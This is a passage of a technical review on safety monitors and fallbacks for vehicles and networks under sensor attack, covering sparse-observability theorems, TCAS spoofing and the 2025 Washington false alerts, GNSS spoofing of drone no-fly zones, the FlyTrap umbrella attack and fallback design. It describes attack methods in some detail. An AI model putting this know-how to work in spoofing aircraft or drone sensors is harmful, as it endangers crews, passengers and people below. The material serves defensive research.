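Suppose the state changes by some amount z. If C Aᵏ z = 0 at every step k, the change never appears in any reading, and z is a hidden direction. An observable system has no hidden direction except z = 0. A system is r-sparse observable if it remains observable after the removal of any r channels. In symbols, for every set Γ of r channels,

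C₍₋Γ₎ Aᵏ z = 0 for all k ≥ 0 only if z = 0,

where C₍₋Γ₎ is C without the rows in Γ.

*Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a vehicle that can move in any direction on a flat surface. It has eight sensors, two for position and two for speed along each of two axes. If any one sensor fails, the others still determine the vehicle's state. But if both position sensors for one axis fail, the monitor can't locate the vehicle along that axis, even if the other six work. The vehicle is therefore 1-sparse observable but not 2-sparse observable. If an opponent corrupts a single position sensor, the monitor can't tell which of the two position readings for that axis is correct, as with the car that had two conflicting distance readings.

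### Why the monitor needs to spare twice as many channels

Earlier research on state estimation had established that the true state of a system with q corrupted channels can be recovered if and only if the system is 2q-sparse observable. Al-Eryani connects this result to runtime assurance by considering a monitor that hands control to the fallback only once the state has passed the trigger boundary. He proves that this monitor keeps the system safe against any falsification of q channels, whatever the primary controller does, if and only if the system is 2q-sparse observable.

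The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The readings contain no noise.
- The monitor and the fallback react without delay.
- The primary controller can push the state along the hidden direction until it leaves the safe set.
- The opponent corrupts the same channels throughout, and can also influence the primary controller.

The restriction to monitors that wait for the trigger boundary also matters, because without it a monitor could satisfy the guarantee by always staying in the fallback.

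The proof that the condition is necessary uses two trajectories that produce identical readings. If removing some set of 2q channels leaves a hidden direction z, a deviation along z appears only in those 2q channels. The opponent corrupts half of them, called Γ₁, and leaves the other half, Γ₂, alone. One trajectory is harmless and stays inside the trigger boundary. The other is the true trajectory, which equals the harmless one plus a deviation s Aᵏ z, with s large enough to take the state out of the safe set.

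The opponent subtracts the deviation from the readings in Γ₁, so it remains visible only in Γ₂. Two explanations now fit everything the monitor receives:

- The system is in danger, and the opponent has corrupted Γ₁.
- The system is fine, and the opponent has corrupted Γ₂.

Each explanation needs only q corrupted channels. The monitor must not interrupt the harmless trajectory, so it cannot interrupt the dangerous one either. With two distance sensors and q = 1, Γ₁ is the sensor that falsely reads 70 metres and Γ₂ is the sensor that correctly reads 45. The opponent can succeed by falsifying only half of the sensors that could reveal the danger.

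The other half of the proof compares two explanations that each assume up to q corrupted channels. They can differ on at most 2q channels. In a 2q-sparse observable system, the remaining channels determine the state, so both explanations describe the same state. The monitor therefore recovers the true state, and the ordinary safety proof applies.

Neither more computing power nor a better detector can distinguish two identical sets of readings. However, the opponent needs an accurate model of the system to produce them. In Al-Eryani's simulations, errors in the opponent's model made some of the deviation show in uncorrupted channels, and the monitor detected it 92% of the time when the error was 1% and 76% of the time when it was 0.5%. The primary controller may also be unable to push the state in the hidden direction. In a simulated ring of six network cells, it couldn't with one or two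 actuators but could with three or more.

### Five monitors under the same attack

If the system fails the condition, the monitor can still keep a list of every state that fits the readings, assuming the opponent has corrupted at most q channels. A set-valued monitor switches to the fallback as soon as any state on this list passes the trigger boundary. Without noise, the true state is always on the list, so the monitor always switches when the true state passes the boundary.

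Al-Eryani compared five monitors on his simulated mobile network. The network's state is how far each cell's load deviates from its target, and a deviation of 1 means overload. The ring could withstand one corrupted channel, but the opponent corrupted two.

| Monitor | Fallback starts | Largest deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses one plausible state, which the opponent selects | never | 52.9 |
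| Fits all readings by least squares | step 14 | 0.77 |
| Switches when the plausible states disagree | step 5 | 0.23 |
| Set-valued | step 13 | 0.58 |
| Set-valued, with outdated states | step 18 | 18.5 |

The set-valued monitor kept the network safe and left the primary controller in charge eight steps longer than the monitor that switched at the first disagreement. The least-squares monitor, which is current practice, also kept the network safe. It underestimated the deviation because it mixes true and false readings, but it still detected the deviation in time. That result comes from one attack and is not guaranteed for others.

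The last row shows a mistake to avoid when implementing the monitor. A monitor needs several successive readings to work out which states are plausible, so its list describes the system as it was a few time steps ago. It then has to calculate what each of those states would have led to by now. When Al-Eryani left out this calculation, the fallback started two time steps after the overload.

A set-valued monitor solves only half of the problem, because an opponent can also add a false danger to the list. If the car is 70 metres from the wall and the opponent makes one of two sensors read 45 metres, the monitor brakes. The opponent can no longer cause a crash this way but can still force the fallback.

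Al-Eryani makes this precise for readings with limited noise. Let v be the largest total noise in the readings the monitor uses. Let γ measure how clearly a change that affects safety shows up in the channels that remain after the removal of the worst 2q. Two plausible states can then differ, as far as safety is concerned, by at most

D = 2v/γ.

Suppose the primary controller should be free to operate up to a deviation of 0.2, and the trigger boundary is at 0.3. Needless fallbacks cannot occur if D is at most 0.1, the gap between the two. His network has γ = 0.913, so D is 0.066 when v = 0.03, which is within the gap, but 0.22 when v = 0.1, which is too large. If γ = 0, no gap is wide enough to rule out needless fallbacks. The set-valued monitor remains safe in all these cases, so the quality of the sensors determines availability.

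Good enough sensors therefore stop an opponent from forcing the fallback with false data. **But an opponent who can push the real state to the trigger boundary (a truthful attack) still controls when the system switches to the fallback, whatever the monitor does.** Al-Eryani also simulated this case by adding real load to one cell. The network stayed safe with up to 2 extra sessions per period and became overloaded at 5. The monitor switched correctly each time, but with 5 extra sessions the fallback was too weak for the network to recover.

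### Commands that are safe in every plausible state

Wan, Xie and colleagues prove a similar trade-off without assuming a linear system. Take one command, such as "keep accelerating", that is safe at 70 metres from the wall and unsafe at 45. Call the probability that a safety check passes it at 45 metres the risk, and the probability that the check rejects it at 70 metres the refusal rate. Let δ measure how different the readings are in the two situations, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if the monitor can always tell them apart. Then

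risk + refusal rate + δ ≥ 1.

The check passes the command with probability 1 − refusal rate when the command is safe, and with probability at most equal to the risk when it is unsafe. These two probabilities can't differ by more than δ. If the readings are identical in both situations, δ is 0, and a check with a 1% risk must refuse the safe command at least 99% of the time. If δ is 0.5, the same check must still refuse it at least 49% of the time.

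Under random noise, the two situations usually produce somewhat different readings, and collecting more readings can raise δ. But an opponent who corrupts enough channels can keep δ at zero for as long as the attack lasts.

The trade-off applies only to commands that are safe in one situation and unsafe in the other. A designer can avoid it by proving in advance that the vehicle can't reach the dangerous state, or by permitting only commands that are safe in every plausible state. For example, the car might be allowed to slow down gently if that is safe at both distances, which gives the opponent less than a full stop would. The vehicle then needs the fallback only when no such command exists.

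Wan, Xie and colleagues then show that the overall risk is at most the probability that the true state ever falls outside the monitor's list, plus the remaining risk in the design-time proof. Like the standard Simplex guarantee, this limit holds for any primary controller but not against falsified sensors, unless the list already allows for the falsification.

Tan and colleagues built a filter that does allow for it. It uses a control barrier function, like those described earlier, but enforces the constraint for every plausible state at once. In their simulation, the opponent corrupted three of the vehicle's eight sensors and made it appear to be in a different place and moving at a different speed. The monitor found four plausible starting states and couldn't determine which was real. The filter kept both the real trajectory and the opponent's false one inside the permitted square, and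 changed the primary controller's commands only when necessary.

The proof requires every plausible state to be inside the safe set at the start, so an opponent might prefer a false state close to the edge. The filter would have to keep that state inside too, which would restrict the real vehicle even in the middle of the square. As with the set-valued monitor, the vehicle would stay safe but lose some freedom of movement.

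The other drawback is the amount of computation required. To find the plausible states, Tan and colleagues tried every way of choosing five uncorrupted sensors out of eight, which is 56 combinations. With 30 sensors, ten of them corrupted, there would be about 30 million combinations, and the monitor would have to repeat the search in every control cycle. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025), a follow-up to their work, presents a faster method for linear systems. Checking a design beforehand is easier. Al-Eryani's test took about three minutes for a network with 503 channels, but it measures how many corrupted channels the design can withstand and doesn't replace the monitor's search while the system is running.

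### Monitoring only what safety depends on

The monitor has to determine whether the system is safe, which may depend on only part of the state. Al-Eryani writes that part as Hx, where x is the state and H is a matrix that selects or combines its components. A hidden direction z is harmless if Hz = 0. So a weaker condition is enough: after any 2q channels are removed, every hidden direction z must satisfy Hz = 0.

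A system's budget, in his terms, is the largest q it can withstand. On the six-cell ring, the budget was 1 when the safety requirement covered every cell. It rose to 2 when the requirement covered one cell or two opposite cells, and to 3 when it covered only the total load. A requirement on three cells gave no improvement. He then tried 32 different networks. Monitoring the total load raised the budget in 78% of them, and monitoring a single cell raised it in 56%, but neither helped in networks laid out as a chain.

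Tan and colleagues had already derived a very similar condition for barrier functions. If one of their vehicle's eight sensors is corrupted, the monitor can't reliably determine the vehicle's position. It can still determine the speed, because any six of the sensors are enough to calculate it along both axes. A designer could therefore use these sensors to guarantee that the vehicle stays under a speed limit, but not that it stays within a boundary on the ground.

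Narrowing the requirement is useful only if the narrower version still describes what safety means. If the vehicle must stay out of a certain area, leaving position out of H makes the proof easier without making the vehicle safer. The designer would have to add position sensors instead.

### Sensors the opponent cannot reach

So far we have assumed that the opponent can corrupt any q channels. Designers often know that some channels are out of the opponent's reach, and the monitor can rely on those. In Al-Eryani's network, six channels carry data from handsets that an opponent might own, and others carry data from counters inside the base stations. With three such counters, the budget was 2 if the monitor treated all channels alike and 6 if it relied on the counters being genuine. In the second case, the opponent could corrupt every handset channel without effect.

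The improvement is abrupt because the three counters determine the complete state by themselves, so the monitor can discard the handset data. The two counters in his original layout did not determine the complete state, and the budget stayed at 1. A designer gains much more from completing a set of trusted sensors that can determine the state by themselves than from adding another sensor the opponent can reach.

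Placement matters as much as number. Two counters in neighbouring cells gave a budget of 2, while two as far apart as possible gave only 1. This is because excess load on a six-cell ring can form a wave that is always zero in two opposite cells, where both counters would miss it, but no such wave is zero in two neighbouring cells. Al-Eryani warns against turning this into a rule, since a different network could reverse the result. A designer has to calculate the best placement for each system.

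For a vehicle, the hard part is establishing that an opponent can't interfere with a sensor. Even a sensor inside the vehicle's body may be vulnerable. Tan and colleagues cite experiments that falsified the speed measurements used by anti-lock brakes, and others that spoofed inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation.

A monitor can still use a sensor that an opponent can tamper with if the designer knows how far the opponent could shift its readings. In *Attack-Aware Intrusion Risk Monitoring for Aerial Surveillance via Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic*, Yan, Kashima and colleagues (2026) use such a limit to restore a risk bound. Their monitor estimates the probability that someone else's drone is inside a no-fly zone. It receives a vulnerable position reading five times a second and a protected but noisier one once a second.

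The monitor calculates every amount of falsification that is physically possible and consistent with the current reading, then reports the highest resulting probability. It does this even when its attack detector raises no alarm, because a small falsification can go undetected. The running estimate of the drone's position uses only the protected readings. If the assumptions hold, the chance that an assessment underestimates the risk is at most 1%.

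In simulated attacks, the monitor underestimated the risk in 0.03% of assessments, compared with 28% for a standard filter that discarded readings after an alarm. When the monitor kept vulnerable readings out of its running estimate, its range of possible falsification contained the true value at least 99% of the time. When the researchers let attacked readings into the estimate, this fell to 53% in a severe test. They also flew a real Crazyflie quadrotor, a small drone, in an indoor arena 2 metres wide.

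Most of the precision comes from the physical limit, which was 18 millimetres in these tests. Using the limit alone made the monitor only 1% more pessimistic on average than using it with the sensor readings. If an opponent can exceed the limit, the risk bound no longer holds, so a designer needs evidence for the limit as strong as the evidence for trusting a sensor. The method also assumes that the opponent doesn't know the drone's current state or the sensor's current noise.

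### From a simulated phone network to vehicles

Al-Eryani's paper is a single-author preprint from October 2026. He tested the results on simulated mobile networks and hasn't yet released the code. However, the main theorem applies to any system that the linear model describes well, and half of its proof rests on established results about state estimation. His budgets are specific to his networks, so the designer of a vehicle can reuse the condition but has to recalculate the budget from the vehicle's own motion and sensors.

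That calculation is sensitive to small errors in the model. When Al-Eryani estimated the model from recorded data, an error of about 0.14% raised the calculated budget from 1 to 3, although the real system hadn't changed. The error made hidden directions look faintly visible, and an exact mathematical test counted them as visible. He recommends ignoring any direction that is too faint to distinguish from noise. An assessor should ask which threshold the designer used for this, because a budget calculated without one may be far too high.

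The assumption that an opponent attacks a fixed set of channels is also weaker for vehicles, because the opponent might disturb the camera at one moment and satellite navigation at the next. Al-Eryani reports that switching between channels defeats some designs that withstand a fixed attack, but he leaves the analysis to a companion paper.

Cameras fit the model least well. A learned vision system computes an object's position from millions of pixels, and no simple matrix C describes that computation. The opponent also may not have to tamper with the sensor or its data link, since a carefully designed object can cause the software to misjudge a genuine image.

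### Drones that follow a person with one camera

*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) tested this on drones that follow a person automatically. Such a drone typically judges distance by how large the person appears in the camera image, and moves closer if the person appears smaller. The researchers designed a patterned umbrella that makes the tracking software lock on to a small part of the pattern, so the drone flies towards the person as if they had moved away. This is a channel attack because the drone calculates a false distance, even though the umbrella is real.

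They flew each of three commercial drones ten times:

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Crashed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | already closer | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | already closer | 80% |

Someone could capture the drone with a net gun at nine metres, and the researchers did capture a Mini 4 Pro this way. They suspect that this model checks the state of its tracking in a way that the two lighter drones don't, but they couldn't confirm this without access to the software. They also made only ten flights per drone, and only one of their umbrella designs worked on the commercial models. They reported the flaw to the manufacturers before publishing.

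The Mini 4 Pro never crashed, so all ten of its flights would meet a safety requirement that covered only collisions. In six of them, though, it came close enough to be captured. If an opponent wants to capture the drone, the definition of the safe set has to include a minimum distance from the person.

More analysis of the same camera image may not help. Xie and colleagues tested published defences that look for inconsistencies in what a vision system detects. One flagged about 61% of the basic attacks, but under 3% once the researchers designed the pattern to keep the tracking consistent. Another flagged an ordinary umbrella more often (66%) than the improved attack (52%). All these defences depend on camera images that the opponent has already influenced.

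Al-Eryani found the same weakness in a monitor that scored software agents by how well their reports agreed. When one agent was simply wrong, its score fell from 1.00 to 0.02. But when the opponent's false data misled all the agents consistently, no score fell below 0.48, even as the system left the safe set.

A drone like this would need a distance measurement that doesn't depend on the camera. With one such sensor, the monitor could detect a conflict between the two measurements and stop the approach, but it couldn't determine which was right. The opponent could no longer draw the drone closer, but could still make it stop following.

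## Learning from false safety alarms in aircraft and drones

Two safety functions in everyday use have responded to false data outside the laboratory, or could be made to. One is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which almost every airliner carries, and the other is the no-fly zone built into many consumer drones. Both are analogues, because neither puts a learned controller under runtime assurance, and people normally fly the airliner and steer the drone. But each function has a monitor that reads outside signals and a simple response that takes priority over whatever the vehicle was doing.

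### How TCAS turns replies into an instruction

TCAS sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, and their transponders reply automatically by radio. *On a Collision Course* (Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2024) explains how TCAS uses these replies to locate the aircraft. TCAS uses the altitude that the other aircraft reports, without measuring it independently. It calculates the distance from the time the reply takes to arrive, which gives the right answer only if the other transponder replies after the standard delay. It works out the direction from the angle at which the signal reaches its antenna.

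TCAS then estimates how soon the two aircraft will be closest:

time remaining ≈ distance / closing speed.

Between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, TCAS warns the crew about 40 seconds before the predicted closest approach and can instruct them to climb or descend at about 25 seconds. If two aircraft are closing at 200 metres per second, the warning comes when they are about 8 kilometres apart and the instruction at about 5. TCAS also uses a minimum distance to catch aircraft that approach very slowly. It gives an instruction only if it predicts that the aircraft will pass too close vertically.

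TCAS normally instructs the pilot to descend if the other aircraft is higher and to climb if it is lower. If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two systems exchange messages so that the aircraft don't both climb or both descend. If the other aircraft has only an older transponder, TCAS selects a direction without this coordination.

According to the NTSB (2026), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, pilots should not manoeuvre on the first warning alone. But they must immediately follow the climb or descend instruction, even if an air traffic controller has just told them to do something else. The rule is strict because of the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, which killed all 71 people on the two aircraft. One crew had obeyed a controller's instruction to descend while TCAS was instructing them to climb.

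### False alerts in a shielded laboratory

Researchers had suspected for years that an attacker could deceive TCAS, since nothing in a reply proves who sent it. Earlier attempts on real equipment failed because a false reply needs very precise timing to produce a believable distance. Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues succeeded against a certified TCAS installation, with its antennas inside a shielded enclosure.

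In one experiment, researchers made a false aircraft appear to approach 25 times. The collision-avoidance system TCAS displayed the aircraft with a median error of about 125 metres, and issued first a warning and then an instruction to avoid it. In another 200 trials, the false aircraft stayed still at very close range, and TCAS issued the instruction within about 20 seconds.

The researchers calculated that a transmitter up to 4.2 kilometres away could make the false aircraft appear right next to the real one. They estimated an about 80% chance of forcing an instruction if an airliner crosses that distance at cruising speed. This estimate is rough and wasn't tested in flight. Airliners reach that speed at around 10 kilometres up, where a transmitter on the ground would be too far away. The enclosure also contained no other traffic on the same frequency. An attacker outdoors would have to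 pick out the right signals, transmit with enough power and know exactly how the target was moving.

In a second attack, the researchers imitated a ground station to turn off TCAS's climb and descend instructions. Ground stations can send TCAS a command that lowers its sensitivity, and at a low enough setting it gives no instructions. The command was meant to reduce nuisance alerts at some airports, according to OPSGROUP, an association for people who run international flights. The F-16's ground collision system has a similar weakness in its list of exceptions.

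The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published an advisory on both flaws, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*, on 21 January 2025. CISA rated the second flaw as more severe, but airlines can fix it by installing a newer transponder or moving to ACAS X, the successor to TCAS. CISA offered no mitigation for false aircraft. It judged both flaws "unlikely to be exploited outside of a lab setting" and knew of no case of anyone using them.

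The manufacturers who answered the researchers saw no need to act because the flaws affect any equipment that follows the standard, which also means no single manufacturer can fix them. Adding authentication to transponder replies would take years. In the meantime, TCAS would still have to accept older transponders, which an opponent could imitate.

ACAS X may not solve the problem of false aircraft either. *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020) simulated attacks on ACAS X and triggered false alerts in 44% of cases, rising to 79% at lower altitudes.

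Longo and colleagues consider it more practical to give each aircraft a check of its own. The aircraft could compare the altitude in a reply with the vertical angle at which the reply arrives. A transmitter on the ground could then no longer pass for an aircraft overhead, so an opponent would have to be above the target to force a descent. The aircraft could also estimate the closing speed from the slight change in frequency that movement causes. Both checks would give the monitor a measurement that doesn't depend on what the sender reports. The researchers did not test either one.

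### The alerts near Washington in March 2025

On 1 March 2025, less than six weeks after the advisory, crews landing at Washington National Airport began receiving instructions to avoid aircraft that nobody could see. An airliner and an Army helicopter had collided near the airport in January, killing 67 people.

*Unknown Target* (Longo, Ratto and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the events from radio recordings and data the aircraft broadcast. Giacomo Longo is the lead author of both TCAS papers. The alerts went on for about three hours. Eight aircraft received instructions to descend, and two of their pilots reported being at only about 1,100 to 1,200 feet. Two more aircraft received only warnings. Three aircraft broke off their landings. Controllers had no unexplained aircraft on radar, and no pilot saw one, although the weather was clear enough for visual approaches.

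According to OPSGROUP, every crew followed the correct procedure and no aircraft came too close to another. The false alarms therefore caused disruption but no accident. Similar sudden manoeuvres have injured passengers and crew on other flights.

Hoag and Sirigu, in *DCA TCAS Anomalies Explained*, analysed the data for Aireon, a company that tracks aircraft by satellite. That stretch of airspace normally has fewer than three such instructions a month. In every alert they examined, the intruder appeared at exactly 2,300 feet, whatever the altitude of the aircraft receiving the alert, and it seemed to have only an older type of transponder. The fixed altitude ruled out common TCAS errors, such as an aircraft detecting itself. Hoag and Sirigu could not tell whether the intruder was really in the air or was a signal from a transmitter on the ground.

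### How well the cause is established

US officials blamed counter-drone equipment. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on 27 March, transcribed in *NTSB Preliminary Report* (2025), Senator Ted Cruz said that the Secret Service and the Navy had been "improperly testing" such equipment, and that the Navy had used the same radio band as TCAS despite a warning from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). When Cruz asked whether this was correct, the FAA's acting head, Chris Rocheleau, said it was. The Secret Service denied testing such equipment on that date, according to Flying's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*.

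In April, Rick Larsen and Bennie Thompson of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) described an FAA briefing in a letter to the departments involved. The FAA had analysed the radio spectrum and traced the alerts to a Secret Service counter-drone system at a nearby military site. It had approved the system for use within certain limits and with filters to protect neighbouring bands, but concluded that the Secret Service had operated it outside those limits. Larsen and Thompson counted ten instructions, two more than the reconstruction, but their count covers the first week of March.

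They also asked whether the Secret Service had been testing the system or responding to a real drone, so it was in doubt whether this was a test at all. Almost a year later, Reuters still attributed the alerts to counter-drone testing, citing the FAA and Cruz (Shepardson (2026), in *US government counter-drone testing disrupted DC flights in 2025*).

Longo, Ratto and colleagues propose a more alarming explanation. They ruled out equipment failure because aircraft from two manufacturers, built between 2004 and 2021, all behaved the same way. They drew a circle around each aircraft, using the distance TCAS had reported for the intruder as the radius. The circles did not all cross at one point, as they would have if the intruder had been stationary. A real aircraft flying alongside each airliner in turn would have been visible. The researchers conclude that a transmitter on the ground probably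 sent replies that gave a false distance, and they reproduced part of this effect in a shielded enclosure.

The researchers call this compelling evidence that someone has already carried out a cyber-attack on TCAS in flight. It does support a ground transmitter, but a deliberate attack by an outsider remains conjecture. There is little evidence of anyone's intentions, and the researchers accept that a counter-drone system could have produced the same pattern. The FAA's account is better supported because it rests on a measurement of the actual source, though the public knows of that measurement only at second hand.

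The official account doesn't explain how equipment that merely shares a band with TCAS could create a steady intruder at one altitude for three hours. Such equipment would probably drown out or garble replies instead. Either the counter-drone system transmitted something very like a transponder's reply, or the account is incomplete.

The result matters more to a monitor's designer than the intention. If a government system caused these alerts by mistake, equipment outside a laboratory produced the conditions for a forced fallback. That would weaken CISA's reassurance about "very specific conditions".

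The known responses concern the transmitters and do not change how TCAS treats a false reply. The Department of Homeland Security opened an internal investigation, and Larsen and Thompson asked whether the department had checked its other counter-drone systems. In February 2026 the FAA briefly closed El Paso's airport over safety concerns about a counter-drone laser being tested nearby.

Longo and colleagues suggest a way to find the source faster. During an alert, an aircraft already broadcasts the distance and direction of the supposed intruder. Their method combines these reports from several aircraft to estimate where a single stationary transmitter could be. Its median error in simulation was 855 metres. For the Washington alerts, two encounters were enough to narrow the search to about 4.3 square kilometres, less than an hour after the first alert. If there is no single stationary transmitter,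 the estimate spreads across the map instead of settling on a wrong place. The method could shorten an attack, but it can't help the first crews, who must respond within seconds.

### False positions and drone no-fly zones

A drone's no-fly zone depends on even less information. The drone calculates its position from satellite signals and compares it with a stored map of airports and other sensitive sites. For years, DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer market, enforced the strictest zones in software. A drone inside one would not start its motors. If a drone in flight calculated a position inside one, it began a countdown and then landed.

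Counterfeit satellite signals can therefore give a drone a false position at an airport many kilometres away and make it land where it actually is, even though the map is correct and the software works as intended.

Central Moscow is the best-known place where this may have been happening. From 2016, people near the Kremlin saw their phones place them at Vnukovo Airport, about 28 kilometres to the southwest. In *Above Us Only Stars* (2019), the Washington research organisation C4ADS used position data broadcast by ships to identify 9,883 suspected cases of satellite-navigation spoofing in Russia, Crimea and Syria, affecting 1,311 vessels since February 2016. Some of the spoofing coincided with visits by President Putin, and C4ADS concluded that protecting him and other officials was a likely purpose.

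It is well established that the spoofing took place. It is reasonable to infer that an airport was chosen as the false position to trigger the no-fly zones in commercial drones, because any false position, or jamming, would have been enough to disrupt navigation. But the data come from ships and phones, which have no such zones, so they can't show that the spoofing ever made a drone land.

The monitor could catch the crudest version by rejecting impossible jumps, such as 28 kilometres between two position readings, and relying for a while on the drone's motion sensors. A false position that drifted towards the airport at a believable 20 metres per second would need about 23 minutes, which is most of the battery life of many small drones. The check does not work when the drone has just been switched on, because there is no earlier position to compare. It also gives little protection if a real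 zone is only a few hundred metres away, because a believable drift would then take seconds.

### DJI's change from enforcement to warnings

In January 2025 DJI stopped enforcing its own no-fly zones in the United States. It switched to zones based on FAA data and relabeled the former no-fly zones "enhanced warning zones", where the app alerts the pilot, who can dismiss the alert and fly. DJI had made a similar change in Britain and several EU countries in 2024.

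DJI argued for this change on the grounds that pilots are responsible for obeying the rules and that its old zones had delayed legitimate flights, including those of emergency services. Although DJI did not present the change as a defence against spoofing, it removes most of what an opponent could gain by making a drone falsely register that it is at an airport, since the drone no longer lands or refuses to take off because of its apparent position alone.

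It also removes a barrier against careless pilots. Four days before the announcement, a small drone had hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles and made a hole in its wing. Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, publicly criticised the decision, warning about pilots who don't know the airspace rules. The drone's software will no longer stop a pilot who dismisses a true warning, which can endanger an aircraft full of people.

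### How common navigation interference has become

In some regions, designers can no longer treat a false satellite position as a rarity, as they could when DJI introduced its zones in the 2010s. The International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, reported in June 2025 that cases of aircraft losing their satellite signal had risen 220% between 2021 and 2024. Sweden's transport agency received 733 reports of interference in 2025 up to late August, compared with 55 in all of 2023.

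These figures come from aircraft and don't show how many drones were affected. They also mix jamming with spoofing, and part of the increase may reflect better reporting. Even so, a drone flying near the Baltic routinely has to cope with bad position data, whether or not anyone is targeting it.

### Who can overrule the alarm

The two functions differ in the points that matter most for a fallback:

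| | TCAS | Enforced drone no-fly zone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who could overrule it | The crew physically could, but the rules forbid it | Nobody on the spot, unless DJI had unlocked the zone |
| Second source | Controllers' radar and the pilots' eyes | The pilot's own knowledge of the location, which the drone ignored |
| Cost of ignoring a true alarm | Possibly a collision between airliners | Possibly a collision with an aircraft, but usually only an illegal flight |

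At Washington the crews had good evidence that the alerts were false. They could see no other aircraft, and the tower told at least one of them that it knew of no traffic ahead. They still obeyed TCAS, and were right to, because pilots often fail to spot a real aircraft in time and controllers can make mistakes, as the Überlingen collision showed. A crew with seconds left can't tell which of two conflicting sources is wrong (the same difficulty as with two disagreeing distance sensors), so the rule is to choose the response that does less harm if it is mistaken, and a needless descent is usually survivable.

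That reasoning depends on the fallback carrying little risk. A descent at 1,200 feet leaves far less room for error than one at 30,000, and below about 1,000 feet TCAS gives no instructions. This limit avoids dangerous manoeuvres and nuisance alarms close to the ground, but it also kept TCAS from giving an instruction in the January collision, which happened at about 300 feet. The NTSB has since asked the FAA to study whether ACAS X could safely give alerts at lower altitudes. If it can, it would protect crews in more real emergencies, but it would also give an opponent near a runway more opportunities to force a manoeuvre.

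The drone's pilot was better placed than the airliner's crew, because someone standing in central Moscow knows for certain that the drone isn't at Vnukovo. DJI's old design didn't use that knowledge when it was needed, while the new one relies on it entirely. A drone that flies itself or has lost its control link can't rely on a pilot, so it would need a second onboard source of position before its designer could safely replace an enforced zone with a warning.

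## Choosing a fallback that an opponent gains little by triggering

An opponent who can create a real danger can still force the fallback, so the designer also has to limit what the opponent gains from it. For example, if a drone's fallback is to land wherever it is, a thief can trigger the fallback and take the drone. The thief would get nothing if the drone instead flew on to a guarded site.

### What the usual fallbacks give away

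Designers tend to choose fallbacks with accidents in mind, and accidents happen at random moments. Suppose a drone can land safely along 95% of its route, but someone could take it if it landed on the other 5%. A random fault then has a 5% chance of bringing it down where it could be taken. An opponent who can choose when to trigger the fallback will wait until the drone is over that 5%, so the designer has to judge each fallback at the worst point of the route.

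| Fallback | What it protects | What it assumes about the surroundings | What a prepared opponent gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brake to a stop | Whatever is ahead | Standing still is safe, and traffic behind can stop too | A stationary target, and perhaps a blocked road |
| Hold position (multirotor) | Nearby people and aircraft | The drone can tell where it is, and help comes before the battery runs out | A stationary target, and time |
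| Loiter in a circle (fixed-wing) | The aircraft, while people sort out the problem | The circle is clear of terrain and traffic | A known flight path, and time |
| Land at once | People below, from a falling or straying aircraft | The ground is clear and in friendly hands | An intact vehicle with its cargo and data |
| Return to base | The vehicle itself | The position estimate is right and the way back is clear | A known route, and the location of the base |
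| Fixed evasive manoeuvre | The vehicle, from an imminent collision | There is room in the direction of escape | Knowledge of where the vehicle will be in a few seconds |
| End the engagement | People whom a weapon might hit by mistake | Not firing is harmless | A surviving target, and time |

Even braking isn't always safe. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that an immediate stop can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing, supporting a person or holding something hazardous. An opponent who forces the first vehicle in a convoy to brake on a narrow road also stops all the vehicles behind it.

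Military drones are often programmed to avoid capture if they lose their control link. *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (2025) names two such fallbacks, returning to base and self-destruction. Self-destruction keeps the drone out of enemy hands, but it lets anyone who can cut the link for long enough destroy the drone without firing at it. Returning usually depends on satellite navigation, which the same opponent may be jamming. Rigoni, Scremin and Conti (2024), in *Towards a Self-rescuing System for UAVs Under GNSS Attack*, propose a way to return to the take-off point without satellite navigation, and stress that wind can push the drone off course at any moment. Even a perfect return shows an observer where the drone took off, and the crew may still be there. Setting the return point some distance from the crew has few drawbacks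 and removes most of what an opponent gains by watching the drone return.

The F-16's standard roll and pull-up to avoid the ground gives an opponent almost nothing to exploit, because it lasts a few seconds and the ground doesn't move in response. A fixed maneuver to avoid another aircraft is riskier, because a hostile pilot who knows its direction can go there first.

Ceasing fire limits what *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) calls damage potential, the harm a failing system could do before a person can correct it. In the paper's most extreme case, an autonomous weapon keeps hitting the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition. Sparing a legitimate target is usually acceptable by comparison, because the operator can try again. But if the weapon is meant to shoot down incoming missiles, ceasing fire lets them through. That weapon needs a narrower fallback, such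 as firing only at objects moving too fast to be an airliner.

### Tractor Beam

*Tractor Beam* (Noh, Kwon and colleagues, 2019), from the Korean university KAIST, provides the best experimental evidence that an attack depends on the fallback. The researchers wanted to protect airports and military bases from drones carrying explosives. Jamming such a drone makes it hover or land, which leaves the explosives at the site being defended. They wanted instead to lead the drone somewhere harmless with counterfeit satellite signals, which they called "safe-hijacking".

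To do this they had to know how each drone responds when it loses satellite navigation. The manuals for three of their four models described a fallback for a lost remote control signal and didn't mention one for lost satellite navigation. The researchers therefore exposed the drones to false signals, with government permission, and recorded which flight mode each one changed to. For the fourth model, the 3DR Solo, they could also read the source code. They sorted drones into four types:

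| Type | On losing satellite navigation | When a signal comes back | Models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | Hovers without it | Hovers, now using the signal | DJI Phantom 3 Standard, DJI Phantom 4 |
| II | Hovers without it | Resumes its planned route | Parrot Bebop 2 |
| III | Hovers without it | Stays in the fallback until the pilot gives a command | 3DR Solo |
| IV | Lands | – | None found |

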